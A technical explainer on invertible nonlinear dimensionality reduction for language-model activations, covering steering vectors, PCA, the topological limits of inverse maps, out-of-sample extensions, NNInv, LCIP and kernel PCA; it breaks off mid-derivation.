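# Invertible nonlinear dimensionality reduction for neural network activations

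## Why analysis and steering need a map in each direction

Dimensionality reduction replaces the many numbers in each data point with a few, with the aim of preserving the pattern of the data. Linear methods use straight axes, while nonlinear methods use axes that can bend, so a single coordinate can follow a curve. Most nonlinear methods only map from many numbers to few, which is enough for drawing a picture. An invertible method also provides a function that maps the few numbers back to a full-sized data point, usually an approximate one. Researchers use invertible methods on neural networks, especially language models, to examine how a network arranges what it has computed and to change its behaviour while it runs.

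The data points here are activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes an input. A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has its own vector of d numbers, where d is in the hundreds or thousands. *VIAS* (2026), a paper on steering one model towards several values at once, describes this vector as the model's running representation, which each layer reads from and writes to and which the model uses to choose the next token. Editing the vector partway through therefore changes what the model does.

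### Linear steering

Steering means changing a network's activations while it runs in order to change its output. The simplest version, linear steering, adds the same vector to every activation. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, give the usual recipe. Run the model on examples that show the wanted behaviour (class 1) and on matched examples that lack it (class 0), and record the activations at one layer. Average each class to get μ₁ and μ₀. The steering direction is the difference of the two means, scaled to length 1:

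v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

Steering replaces each activation a with a + αv during generation, where α is the strength. If α equals the distance between the two class means, the average class-0 activation would move exactly onto the average class-1 activation.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes Activation Addition as taking the difference between the activations of two prompts and adding it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts and adds the average at every position during generation. Neither method changes the model's weights, so both need far less compute than retraining.

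None of this requires dimensionality reduction, because the vector v is already in activation space. Raval and colleagues point out that a method that moves along a straight line doesn't need to separate the part of the space that contains data from the rest. But adding v shifts every activation in the same direction and by the same amount, wherever it starts. If the activations for a concept lie along a curve (the days of the week form a circle in some models), a straight shift will move many of them off it. Coordinates that follow the curve would avoid this, but using them requires computing the coordinates of a new activation, changing them, and mapping the result back to an activation that the network can use.

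### The two maps, and PCA as the base case

The forward map φ takes an activation, a point in d dimensions, to its k reduced coordinates, with k much smaller than d. The inverse map ψ takes k coordinates to a point in activation space. Applying one after the other gives the round trip, ψ(φ(a)), and what the round trip loses is the residual:

r = a − ψ(φ(a))

Analysis needs both maps as much as steering does. A researcher needs φ to see where a new prompt falls among the old ones, and ψ to see what an empty spot on the chart represents. In *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, Wang and Telea (2024) study a technique that uses ψ to draw how a classifier divides its input space. The technique sends each pixel of a two-dimensional image through ψ, runs the classifier on the result and colours the pixel according to the classifier's output.

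Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method, has both maps in closed form. Let μ be the mean of the training activations, and let W be a matrix with d rows and k columns, whose columns are the k perpendicular unit directions along which the activations vary most. (They are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.) Then

φ(a) = Wᵀ(a − μ)

ψ(z) = μ + Wz

The round trip ψ(φ(a)) returns the point nearest to a on a flat k-dimensional sheet through the mean, and the residual is perpendicular to that sheet. No other flat sheet of k dimensions gives a smaller average squared residual on the training data. The same formula applies to new activations. In the other order, φ(ψ(z)) = z for every z, because WᵀW is the identity matrix. If an editor picks coordinates and maps them back, the resulting activation therefore has those coordinates.

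PCA is linear, so moving the coordinates from z to z + αu, for some direction u, shifts the activation by αWu regardless of the starting point z. Steering in PCA coordinates is therefore linear steering with the direction confined to the PCA subspace. With a curved ψ, the same change of coordinates shifts the activation differently at different starting points, which is the reason to use a nonlinear map. *Why should autoencoders work?* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2023) draws the same distinction between data that lie on a linear set, where PCA is effective, and data that do not, where the problem is harder.

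### Four requirements for nonlinear steering

Raval and colleagues list what a nonlinear steering method must be able to do. PCA can do all of it except keep residuals small where the data is curved.

1. Linear operations must make sense in the reduced space. The steering recipe takes means and subtracts them, so a mean of coordinates has to stand for something in the middle of the class. Compass bearings show how this can fail. The average of 350° and 10° is 180°, which is due south, although both bearings point almost due north. A steering direction computed from such averages could point anywhere.

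2. The reduced space must capture the data with small residuals and few dimensions. Suppose the coordinates account for a tenth of the variance of the activations. Then ψ(φ(a)) is a poor substitute for a, and a model that carries on from it has lost most of what its earlier layers computed. Adding the residual back after the edit rescues that content, but the edit still reaches only the tenth that the coordinates describe. If the behaviour sits mostly in the rest, little will happen.

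3. The forward map must be a function that accepts new points. Each token that a model generates brings an activation that nobody had when fitting the method. t-SNE and UMAP, the two methods behind most scatterplots of high-dimensional data, run an optimisation that places a fixed set of points. Raval and colleagues object that a new point would mean running it again, which would rearrange the chart and leave the old steering direction pointing at nothing in particular. For UMAP this is too strong, since its software has a function for placing new points, as *FloDR* (2026) notes in presenting a rival method. The worry does apply to any method without an out-of-sample extension, meaning a rule that gives coordinates to points outside the training set.

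4. It must be possible to invert the forward map, at least approximately. Without an inverse, steering ends as an arrow on a chart. The next layer of the network needs d numbers and the edit has produced k. Many methods stop here: *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Diffusion Maps in Practice* (2026) observes that diffusion maps, like most other nonlinear methods, come with no inverse, and describes work that trained a separate neural network to supply one.

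Raval and colleagues conclude that kernel PCA, which performs PCA after an implicit nonlinear transformation, is the most natural choice. They say the inverse is its hardest part.

Their last requirement is hard to check. A small residual on training data shows only that ψ works at coordinates that real activations occupy. Steering moves the coordinates elsewhere, possibly to a point where no activation has landed. Wang and Telea note that inverse maps in general have no true answer to compare with at such points, so we can't directly measure ψ's error there.

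### A circle, worked by hand

Suppose d = 2, k = 1, and the training activations all lie on the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Let φ give the angle of a point, from −180° to 180°, and let ψ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ). For any point on the circle, the round trip is exact, so the residual is zero. One PCA coordinate can keep only half the variance, because the circle varies equally in all directions. If PCA keeps the horizontal coordinate, the points at 30° and −30° both get 0.866, and PCA reconstructs both as (0.866, 0).

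Now a new activation arrives, slightly off the circle:

a = 1.2 (cos 30°, sin 30°) = (1.039, 0.600)

The angle of a is 30°, so φ(a) = 30° and the round trip gives ψ(30°) = (0.866, 0.500). The residual, (0.173, 0.100), has length 0.2 and points straight outwards from the circle. The angle captures everything about a except its distance from the centre, which the residual captures.

Editing the angle with the same two maps keeps a point on the circle, which a straight-line edit generally does not. The midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71 and lies well inside the circle. The halfway angle is 45°, which ψ sends to (0.707, 0.707), with length 1. Reusing a fixed steering vector causes a larger error. The step from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is the vector (−1, 1). Adding it to (0, 1) gives (−1, 2), which is more than twice as far from the centre as any training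 point. Adding 90° to the angle instead gives (−1, 0), which is on the circle.

### What "invertible" can mean

Every point on the ray at 30° has the same angle, and ψ can return only one of them. Any continuous forward map to fewer dimensions has such collisions, and *Metaphors in systolic geometry* (Guth, 2010) recounts how this was discovered. In the 1870s, Georg Cantor found that a space of few dimensions has as many points as a space of many, so one-to-one maps between them exist. These maps are useless as coordinates because they are discontinuous and can send nearby points far apart. L. E. J. Brouwer proved, in work that began in 1909, that no continuous map from n dimensions to fewer is one-to-one, however curved the map is. The linear case follows from ordinary algebra, since a matrix that reduces the dimension always sends some directions to zero.

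Guth states a stronger version for a cube with sides of length 1. Any continuous map from the cube to fewer dimensions gives the same coordinates to some pair of points at least 1 apart. Since ψ returns a single point for both, at least one of them has a residual of 0.5 or more.

Lui, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Dimensionality Reduction has Quantifiable Imperfections*, restate the limit in terms of neighbours. Perfect recall means that points close to an activation stay close in the reduced coordinates, and perfect precision means that points close in the reduced coordinates were close to begin with. No map to fewer dimensions than the data fill can have both throughout a region. For continuous maps with a bound on how fast they stretch distances, the worst-case precision falls exponentially with the number of dimensions lost. This number is counted from the dimensions the data fill.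 If activations with thousands of entries lie near a three-dimensional set, reducing them to three dimensions loses none of the dimensions they fill.

So an exact inverse is possible only on a lower-dimensional set inside activation space, such as the circle inside the plane. *Autoencoding Dynamics* (Kvalheim and Sontag, 2025) states that continuous φ and ψ with zero residual on a set exist if and only if the set fits into k-dimensional space without tearing or overlapping itself. The output of ψ is also low-dimensional. Wang and Telea tested three techniques that map a two-dimensional picture back into data space and found that each produced a surface, however many dimensions the data had, so the picture leaves out most of the space around that surface.

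Authors also use "invertible" in other senses. It can mean that edited coordinates have a pre-image, an activation whose coordinates are exactly the chosen ones. PCA guarantees this everywhere, even though its round trip loses information. It can also mean that the method discards nothing. The two chart coordinates in *FloDR* are not enough to recover the input, so the method keeps extra numbers alongside them, which allows the complete map to be reversed exactly.

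Inverting the network is a separate problem from inverting φ. A language model maps a text to an activation, so inverting it means finding the text that produced a given activation. The inverse map ψ only maps the k coordinates back to an activation, so even a perfect round trip would leave the text unknown. Even if an activation uniquely identifies its text, φ may discard the identifying detail when it reduces the activation to k numbers. After an edit, there may be no text that would produce the resulting activation.

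### One coordinate cannot go round a loop

The angle works as a coordinate on the circle except at the seam, where 180° meets −180°. The points at 179° and −179° are neighbours on the circle, but their coordinates differ by 358°, and the average of the two is 0°, on the far side. When a class of activations straddles the seam, averaging the angles puts its mean in the wrong place, as happened with the compass bearings.

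No continuous coordinate that gives each point of a circle a single number can be inverted everywhere. Let f be any such coordinate on a circle of radius 1, and compare opposite points by setting g(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ + 180°). Moving half a turn swaps the two points, so g(θ + 180°) = −g(θ). Since g is continuous, it must be zero at some angle, where two opposite points share a coordinate. The map ψ from coordinates back to activations returns the same point for both. They are 2 apart, so at least one of them has a residual of 1 or more. The designer therefore has to accept either a coordinate that jumps or a round trip that fails.

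Kvalheim and Sontag (2025) prove the general result. When the data fill more dimensions than the reduced space has, the worst residual on every patch of the data stays above some fixed size, whichever continuous maps are used. When the dimensions match and the data form a closed shape with no edge, like a circle or a sphere, continuous maps can reconstruct small patches perfectly but not the whole shape.

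In *Topological Obstructions to Autoencoding*, Batson, Haaf and colleagues (2021) observed this during training. They trained an autoencoder with one reduced coordinate on evenly spaced points on the unit circle. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns φ and ψ together by reducing the residual. It reproduced the circle well except around one angle, where it scattered neighbouring points all round the circle. The squared error there was about 1,000 times that of a typical point. There was nothing special about that angle, and when they thinned out the training data in one region, the break moved there. This suggests that in practice the break will tend to settle where examples are scarce.

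A map can have a low average error and still reproduce some points badly. Kvalheim and Sontag (2023) prove that suitable maps can reproduce all but an arbitrarily small part of the data as closely as one likes, so the average squared error can shrink towards zero while the worst error does not. The well-reproduced part can also stay in one piece, which lets an editor move between any two of its points through the reduced coordinates, though the path may be long. On a circle with a seam at 180°, moving from 170° to −170° without crossing the seam takes 340° instead of 20°. The theorem shows only that such maps exist, and in the paper's experiments some training runs left the well-reproduced part in separate pieces.

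Adding a second coordinate removes the seam, because cos θ and sin θ together describe a circle continuously. The toy example already has only two dimensions, so this doesn't reduce it, but for a loop in a thousand-dimensional space it still removes 998 dimensions. However, the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1) in these coordinates is again (0.5, 0.5), which is inside the loop, so an edit has to follow the loop through the reduced space instead of cutting across it. Making the reduced space itself a circle removes the seam from the data, but not from the space around them. *Topological Constraints on Homeomorphic Auto-Encoding* (2018) proves that a forward map from the whole space onto a loop, if it is faithful on the data, must be discontinuous somewhere else. For the angle, one such place is the centre of the circle, where the angle is undefined and where the mean of activations spread evenly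 round the loop would fall.

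## Adding the missing maps to methods that only place the training points

PCA comes with both maps because it computes its coordinates with a formula. The best-known nonlinear methods have no such formula and only take n training activations, a₁ to aₙ, and return n positions in the reduced space, z₁ to zₙ. Researchers have since found ways to add the missing maps, usually one at a time. How these additions behave away from the training points matters most for editing.

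### How the methods find positions

Isomap, locally linear embedding, Laplacian eigenmaps and diffusion maps each build an n × n matrix that describes which training points are neighbours, and take the coordinates from its eigenvectors. Duque, Morin and colleagues (2020), in *Extendable and invertible manifold learning with geometry regularized autoencoders*, call them spectral methods for this reason. They differ in what the matrix contains:

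- Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two points along the shortest chain of links. On a curved sheet, the chain follows the sheet instead of cutting through empty space. The positions are those whose straight-line distances best match the chain distances.
- Locally linear embedding writes each point as a weighted average of its neighbours, then finds low-dimensional positions that satisfy the same averages.
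- Laplacian eigenmaps gives each pair of neighbours a weight wᵢⱼ and minimises the sum of wᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², with a constraint that stops all the points from collapsing onto one spot.
- Diffusion maps turns the weights into the probabilities of a random walk from point to point. Two points end up close together if walks that start from them spread through the data in a similar way.

t-SNE and UMAP use gradient descent instead. Sainburg, McInnes and Gentner (2020), in *Parametric UMAP embeddings for representation and semi-supervised learning*, set out the two side by side. t-SNE centres a bell curve on each training point and converts distances into probabilities pᵢⱼ, which are high for close neighbours. It defines matching probabilities for the positions,

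qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / (the sum of the same expression over all pairs)

and moves the positions to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). UMAP computes its neighbour probabilities from

p(j|i) = exp(−(‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance from aᵢ to its nearest neighbour and σᵢ adapts to how crowded the area is. Its qᵢⱼ has a similar shape to t-SNE's but no sum underneath, and its loss penalises both neighbours that end up apart and distant points that end up together.

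All six methods solve directly for the positions of the training points. An eigenvector of an n × n matrix has n entries, one for each training point, and gradient descent on n positions ends with n positions, so neither gives a position for a new activation. Duque and colleagues point out that this can happen even in the linear case. Classical multidimensional scaling, which finds positions from a table of distances, can give the same coordinates as PCA, but only PCA also gives a function that maps new points.

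### The Nyström formula

For the spectral methods, the eigenvector equation itself suggests how to place a new point. Let κ(a, b) be the similarity between two activations, and K the matrix of similarities between training activations. An eigenvector u with eigenvalue λ satisfies Ku = λu. Written out for training point i and divided by λ, this is

uᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ κ(aᵢ, aⱼ) uⱼ

So the coordinate of every training point is already a weighted sum of the coordinates of all the training points, and the weights are its similarities to them. The Nyström formula puts a new activation a in place of aᵢ:

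u(a) = (1/λ) Σⱼ κ(a, aⱼ) uⱼ

At a training point it returns the original coordinate. A reduced space of k dimensions uses k such sums, one for each eigenvector.

If two training points have similarity 0.5 to each other and 1 to themselves, one eigenvector of K has eigenvalue 0.5 and puts the points at 0.71 and −0.71. A new activation with similarities 0.8 and 0.6 to them gets the coordinate (1/0.5) × (0.8 × 0.71 − 0.6 × 0.71), or about 0.28, slightly towards the first point. With this kernel, an activation unlike either point has similarities near zero, so its coordinate is also near zero, like that of a point halfway between them.

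Duque and colleagues list two practical drawbacks. Placing m new points takes n × m similarity computations, with the whole training set in memory, and the user has to tune the kernel width so that new points fall within its range.

A more serious fault arises when implementations save computation by setting small similarities to zero or keeping only those between nearest neighbours, as many do. Monnig, Fornberg and Meyer (2013), in *Inverting Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction with Scale-Free Radial Basis Function Interpolation*, show that this makes the Nyström formula discontinuous. As an activation moves, its similarity to a training point can drop abruptly to zero, which makes its coordinate jump. They advise against using the formula at all with nearest-neighbour matrices.

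The weighted sum also works for positions that are not eigenvectors. *Random Forest Autoencoders for Guided Representation Learning* (Aumon, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. If the training positions are the rows of a matrix Z, the weights K⁻¹Z make the weighted sums reproduce them (with a pseudo-inverse if K has no inverse). For eigenvector coordinates this reduces to Nyström, but Z could also come from t-SNE. A simpler rule, which locally linear embedding uses by default, places the new point at a weighted average of the training positions, so the point can't leave the region they surround, whatever the new activation is.

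### Optimising one point, or training a network

UMAP's software places new points by a short optimisation. According to Duque and colleagues, it gives each new point a starting position based on its similarity to the training points, then runs the usual gradient descent with the training positions as a fixed reference. This leaves the chart unchanged, so a steering direction computed from it keeps its meaning.

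*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) gives a more formal basis for this kind of placement. t-SNE and UMAP don't define a map over the whole input space, but the paper constructs one using the leave-one-out assumption from statistics, that adding, removing or changing a single point has a negligible effect on the result. If this holds, we can keep the old positions fixed and place only the new point.

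However, a map defined by optimisation need not be continuous. Suppose an activation moves gradually from one cluster to another. The loss for placing it on the chart can have a local minimum beside each cluster. When the second minimum becomes lower than the first, the best position jumps across the chart. The minimum that gradient descent finds also depends on where it starts.

The other approach computes the positions with a neural network, so that zᵢ = φ(aᵢ). The loss stays the same, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights. A new activation then needs only one pass through φ. The tutorial *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) distinguishes parametric UMAP, which learns the weights, from ordinary UMAP, which learns the positions.

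Parametric t-SNE came first, in 2009. The denominator of t-SNE's qᵢⱼ sums over every pair of points, so computing it exactly would mean sending the whole dataset through the network at each training step. Parametric t-SNE instead splits the data into large batches (5,000 points each in the original paper) and treats each as a separate problem, so it doesn't explicitly preserve relationships between points in different batches. UMAP's qᵢⱼ has no such sum. Each training step pulls together some pairs of neighbours and pushes apart some randomly chosen pairs, so a batch can in principle be as small as one pair.

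Sainburg and colleagues found that parametric UMAP made two-dimensional charts about as good as ordinary UMAP's. It took longer to train, by less than a factor of ten, but it placed held-out points several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary UMAP or t-SNE, and only slightly slower than PCA. This speed matters for a language model because every token it generates would have to be placed.

The same experiments give a reason to doubt that UMAP is the right starting point for editing. t-SNE and UMAP preserved neighbourhoods well in two dimensions, but with 64 coordinates, PCA, autoencoders and parametric t-SNE all preserved them better than any version of UMAP. Someone editing activations doesn't need to plot the reduced space and could well want more than two coordinates.

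One can also run the original method first, then train a network to reproduce the positions it assigns. This works for any method, but Sainburg and colleagues found that small networks did worse this way than when trained directly on UMAP's loss. A network that can't match every position exactly should at least preserve each point's neighbours, but training on positions alone doesn't show which errors would change those neighbours. Aumon and colleagues add that a network trained only to match positions often memorises them and generalises badly.

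Their random forest autoencoder is an attempt to fix this. A random forest is a large set of decision trees trained to predict labels, and two activations count as similar if they often end up in the same leaf of a tree. The forward network doesn't receive the activation itself. It receives the activation's similarities to a set of representative training points, a tenth of the training set in the main experiments. The loss has two parts:

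λ × (error in reconstructing the similarities) + (1 − λ) × ‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖²

where zᵢ* is the position that an earlier spectral-style method, RF-PHATE, gave to training point i. With λ = 0 the network only imitates those positions.

Across 20 datasets, a classifier that used only neighbouring points in the reduced space labelled 83.1% of new points correctly. The weighted-average extension of RF-PHATE reached 79.4%, parametric t-SNE 71.2% and parametric UMAP 65.5%. The last two were trained without labels, so the fairer comparison is with supervised parametric UMAP, which reached 79.7%. Setting λ = 0 gave 80.6%, so the reconstruction term accounts for some of the gain. Setting λ = 1 gave 83.7% but preserved large-scale distances less well.

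For steering, the labels could be the two classes of behaviour, and new activations would not need labels. But the decoder outputs similarities rather than activations, so this method provides only a forward map.

### Can t-SNE and UMAP accept new points?

The original t-SNE algorithm has to rerun its optimisation to place a new point, as Raval and colleagues object. Their objection does not apply to UMAP's own transform, the parametric versions of t-SNE and UMAP, or the weighted sums that can extend any set of positions, because these all place new points without changing the existing chart.

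Their remarks on the older methods are sounder. They accept that Isomap and Laplacian eigenmaps can be extended to new points, but object that the extension depends heavily on how the original neighbour graph was pruned. The jumps that Monnig and colleagues found in the Nyström formula are an example. They also accept that locally linear embedding gives a function, but complain that it relies on small neighbourhoods, which are hard to define in high dimensions without an enormous amount of data.

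The main objection is instability. A useful forward map should give nearly equal activations nearly equal coordinates, and it should place activations unlike the training set sensibly. A network is continuous, but it may still be steep in places, so a small change in the activation can move the coordinates a long way. None of the extensions is guaranteed to place unfamiliar activations sensibly. The plain Nyström formula sends them to the middle of the embedding, a weighted average keeps them inside the cloud of training points, and a network can put them anywhere. Steering a model produces such activations more often, because each edit changes the input to everything that follows.

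### From coordinates back to activations

The inverse map ψ can also be built from the training set, which provides n positions zᵢ, each paired with its activation aᵢ. The map has to interpolate between these positions. The crudest method averages the activations of the nearest positions, giving closer ones more weight. Depending on the weights, it tends either to copy a single neighbour or to blur several together.

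iLAMP, from 2012, fits a small linear model instead. For each chosen position it takes nearby training pairs and finds a matrix and a shift that carry their positions to their activations, then applies the same matrix and shift to the chosen position. Each position gets its own fit, so the result can jump where the set of neighbours changes. Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*, give this lack of continuity as the reason for the next method, which uses radial basis functions.

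A radial basis function g depends only on distance. The inverse map is a sum of copies of g, one centred on each training position:

ψ(z) = Σⱼ g(‖z − zⱼ‖) bⱼ

Each bⱼ is a vector with d numbers. The requirement that ψ(zᵢ) = aᵢ for every training point gives a linear system,

GB = X

where G is the n × n matrix with entries g(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖), the rows of B are the unknown vectors bⱼ, and the rows of X are the training activations. Solving it once gives B = G⁻¹X, and after that each new position costs one weighted sum.

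How well this works depends on g. A Gaussian requires choosing a width. Wide Gaussians give smoother and often more accurate results, but they make the rows of G nearly identical, so rounding errors dominate the solution. Monnig and colleagues recommend g(r) = r³, which has no width to choose. They add a constant and a linear term to ψ, which keep it from growing too fast outside the training data.

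With training points at 0°, 90° and 180° on the circle from the previous section, the cubic version maps 45° to (0.5, 0.69), which is 0.85 from the centre. The true point is at distance 1, and the average of the two neighbouring training points, (0.5, 0.5), is at distance 0.71. So the curve bends in the right direction but passes inside the circle, and more training points would bring it closer.

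Monnig and colleagues tested the inverse map on real images, all scaled to length 1, by leaving out one image at a time and reconstructing it from its coordinates. The left-out image had still helped to determine the coordinates, so the test measures only the inverse map.

| Data | Coordinates | Cubic | Best Gaussian | Best neighbour average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s | 10 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.175 |
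| Handwritten 8s | 10 | 0.354 | 0.369 | 0.379 |
| Frames of one face on video | 15 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 0.060 |

The cubic function had the lowest average error for every digit and for the face, but the differences between rows are more important than those between inverses. With ten coordinates, the error for the 8s was more than a third of the length of the image, whichever inverse was used. The face is an easy case because successive video frames are nearly duplicates.

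UMAP has its own inverse, which, according to Sainburg and colleagues, relies on a Delaunay triangulation. This joins the training positions into triangles so that the software can find which training positions surround a chosen position. In more dimensions, the triangles become higher-dimensional pieces whose number can grow extremely fast, so they left the method out of their 64-dimensional comparison. In two dimensions, the inverse reconstructed data better than PCA, but usually worse than a decoder trained with parametric UMAP.

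Sainburg and colleagues also used that decoder to edit photographs of faces. They mapped the photographs to coordinates, used linear regression to find the direction in the reduced space that went with each labelled feature, and added or subtracted that direction before decoding. This let them add glasses to a face or remove them. It worked even when the forward network was trained on UMAP's loss alone, though the errors were slightly lower when both networks were also trained to reconstruct the data.

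### NNInv

NNInv learns the inverse by ordinary regression. In *Deep Learning Inverse Multidimensional Projections*, Espadoto, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019) project a sample of the data with any projection method, train a network to predict each data point from its two coordinates, and test it on held-out points. Their network had four hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and training took about 150 passes through the data.

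*UnProjection* (Espadoto, Appleby and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, tested 1,536 configurations and found that much smaller networks did nearly as well. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, the best network had an average error of 0.062 per pixel. This is nearly half the dataset's average pixel value, which is only about 0.13 because most of each image is black. NNInv still had one of the lowest errors in the comparison with iLAMP and radial basis functions. The error comes largely from the projection, since two coordinates don't determine how a digit looks.

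For 40,000 points or more, NNInv was about ten times as fast as radial basis functions and nearly a hundred times as fast as iLAMP. Its output layer can produce only values between 0 and 1, which suits pixels. Language model activations can be negative or large, so the user would have to rescale them or replace the layer.

The 2021 paper also tested the round trip in reverse. For each pixel y of a 400 × 400 chart, it computed φ(ψ(y)) and measured the result's distance from y. With NNInv, the result stayed close to y over most of the chart, with fewer jumps than with the two other methods tested. This check is more relevant to editing because it tests whether the edited activation has the coordinates the editor chose. PCA returns exactly to y, as the previous section showed, but this isn't guaranteed when φ and ψ are developed separately. The check also requires a forward map that accepts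 new points, so it can't be done with the original t-SNE.

### Loss-controlled inverse projection

Every inverse described so far returns one fixed activation for each position, so from two coordinates it can reach only a surface in the data space. Wang and colleagues' loss-controlled inverse projection (LCIP) adds a second input, a short code for the information that the projection lost.

The inputs are data points and their two coordinates z from any projection method. An encoder network takes a data point a and outputs a code c of 16 numbers. A decoder network takes the coordinates and the code and reconstructs the data point, so that Dec(z, c) ≈ a. If the two networks are trained only on reconstruction, the decoder can ignore the coordinates, because 16 numbers can hold most of the information in a small image, including everything in the two coordinates.

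An adversary closes off this shortcut. It is a third network, trained to predict the coordinates z from the code c. The encoder and decoder train to minimise

J = (reconstruction error) − λ × (the adversary's error)

so the encoder gains by removing from c anything that helps to predict z. Values of λ between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well. The adversary faces a moving target, so Wang and colleagues update it five times for each update of the other two networks.

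To check whether this worked, they froze the encoder and trained a new network to predict the coordinates from the codes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that this network explained on held-out data.

| Data | Projection | R² with adversary | R² without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | UMAP | 0.032 | 0.900 |
| Handwritten digits | t-SNE | 0.011 | 0.892 |
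| Clothing images | UMAP | 0.201 | 0.968 |
| Clothing images | t-SNE | 0.096 | 0.944 |
| Phone motion sensors | UMAP | 0.098 | 0.862 |
| Phone motion sensors | t-SNE | 0.170 | 0.892 |
| Animal faces | UMAP | 0.014 | 0.402 |
| Animal faces | t-SNE | 0.024 | 0.500 |

The separation is good but not perfect, and a stronger predictor might find more. Wang and colleagues tested its effect on editing with two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 7. They moved the coordinates and the code from one digit to the other independently, in ten steps each. With the adversary, moving the coordinates changed which digit appeared, and moving the code changed the handwriting. Without the adversary, moving the coordinates had no effect. A decoder trained that way could have an excellent round trip and still be useless for editing through the coordinates.

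When a user selects an empty place on the chart, there is no data point to encode, so LCIP estimates a code c(z) for the coordinates z by interpolating the codes of the training points. It can interpolate from the ten nearest neighbours or with radial basis functions. The two methods gave very similar results, and Wang and colleagues prefer radial basis functions because they give a smoother interpolation in theory. With no further input, LCIP is an ordinary inverse map, ψ(z) = Dec(z, c(z)).

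The user can then pull part of the surface towards a chosen data point. The user picks a source position zₛ and a target data point aₜ, and LCIP computes the difference between their codes, Δ = Enc(aₜ) − c(zₛ). The inverse map becomes

ψ(z) = Dec(z, c(z) + α exp(−‖z − zₛ‖² / 2σ²) Δ)

where α sets how hard to pull and σ how far the pull spreads across the chart. With α = 0 nothing changes. Moving α towards 1 gives the source the target's code while it keeps its own coordinates. In one demonstration with animal faces, a sad-looking puppy began to smile like the target dog but kept its own fur and ears.

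Identity and style are not as separate as this suggests. When Wang and colleagues used a negative α to turn a cheetah's head the other way, the cheetah began to change into a tiger at about −0.55. Cheetahs and tigers overlap in the projection, so the projection lost the difference between them and the code captured it. What the code controls therefore depends on the data and the projection method, and can't be known in advance.

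Wang and colleagues compared LCIP with iLAMP, radial basis functions and NNInv, training on 5,000 points and testing on another 5,000 from each dataset.

LCIP's error on held-out points was about the same as the other methods' when it used interpolated codes, and lower on the digits and clothing when it used each point's true code. The second comparison favours LCIP because its decoder then has 18 numbers to work from, while the others have two. LCIP's images looked more like real digits and animals in gaps between the training positions, where nobody can measure the error. LCIP was also less sensitive to outliers. Where a single 2 had landed among the 4s and 6s, iLAMP and radial basis functions produced a 2, while LCIP produced a 6.

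LCIP's output changed the most gradually of the four methods as the position moved across the chart, as measured by the gradient of ψ at each pixel. In a study with 15 people, 11 to 15 of them, depending on the sequence, put six shuffled in-between images back in the right order. They correctly distinguished real animal faces from LCIP's only 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, partly because the generated faces looked cleaner.

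LCIP took slightly longer to train than NNInv because of its adversary, and about as long per point after training. Radial basis functions were about as fast as both, and only iLAMP was much slower. Espadoto and colleagues, however, reported a tenfold speed gap between radial basis functions and NNInv, so the gap probably depends on the implementation and hardware.

Pulling towards a single target raised the local dimension of the reachable set from about two to about three. Even so, participants could transfer a smile from one dog to another but generally failed to transfer it to a cat. Wang and colleagues suspect that a smiling cat lies outside the region spanned by the training data.

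Editing a network's activations would be simpler than this in one respect, because the activation a is available and the encoder can compute its code directly instead of interpolating it. An editor could compute z = φ(a), change it to z′ and decode Dec(z′, Enc(a)). Much like adding back the residual, this would change what the coordinates describe and keep the rest, but the decoder could adapt the rest to the new position. This approach would need a φ that accepts new activations, which LCIP doesn't provide.

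Wang and colleagues didn't test LCIP on a language model. Their closest test used the animal faces, where each data point was a 512-number code from inside an image generator. They expect the method to work on abstract feature vectors too, but warn that people would find it harder to control because they can't see what changed by looking at the vector. With a language model, someone editing an activation could at least run the rest of the network and read the output.

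## Kernel PCA and the problem of finding a pre-image

Kernel PCA maps each activation nonlinearly into a higher-dimensional space and runs ordinary PCA there, which lets its coordinates follow curves. It has a formula for the coordinates of new activations, so the forward map needs no separate extension. The inverse map has no such formula, so researchers have proposed several approximations since the late 1990s.

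### PCA on enlarged activations

PCA finds only flat sheets because each of its coordinates is a weighted sum of the activation's entries (plus a constant). If we also give it squares and products of the entries, its coordinates can bend. Suppose an activation is a single number x, and replace it with three features:

F(x) = (x², √2 x, 1)

A weighted sum of these is a quadratic function of x. The √2 makes the inner product of two feature vectors come out neatly:

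F(x) · F(y) = x²y² + 2xy + 1 = (xy + 1)²

A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two points' features directly from the original points, such as κ(x, y) = (xy + 1)² when the points are single numbers. For activations a and b with d entries each, the kernel (a · b + 1)² corresponds to features that include all the entries, their squares and their pairwise products. With d = 2,048 there are about 2.1 million features, but computing the kernel takes only about 2,048 multiplications.

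Inner products are all that PCA requires, so kernel PCA never has to write out the features. Fitting it takes three steps:

1. Compute the n × n matrix K of kernel values between the training activations.
2. Centre the matrix. PCA subtracts the mean of the data, which here is the mean of the features. In terms of inner products, the subtraction becomes K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (mean of row i) − (mean of row j) + (mean of all entries).
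3. Find the eigenvectors u of K̃ with the k largest eigenvalues λ, each scaled to length 1.

Each eigenvector gives a direction in the feature space,

v = (1/√λ) Σᵢ uᵢ F̃(aᵢ)

where F̃ stands for the centred features. The sum has squared length uᵀK̃u = λ, so dividing by √λ gives v length 1, as in PCA. The coordinate of any activation a is the inner product of v with F̃(a):

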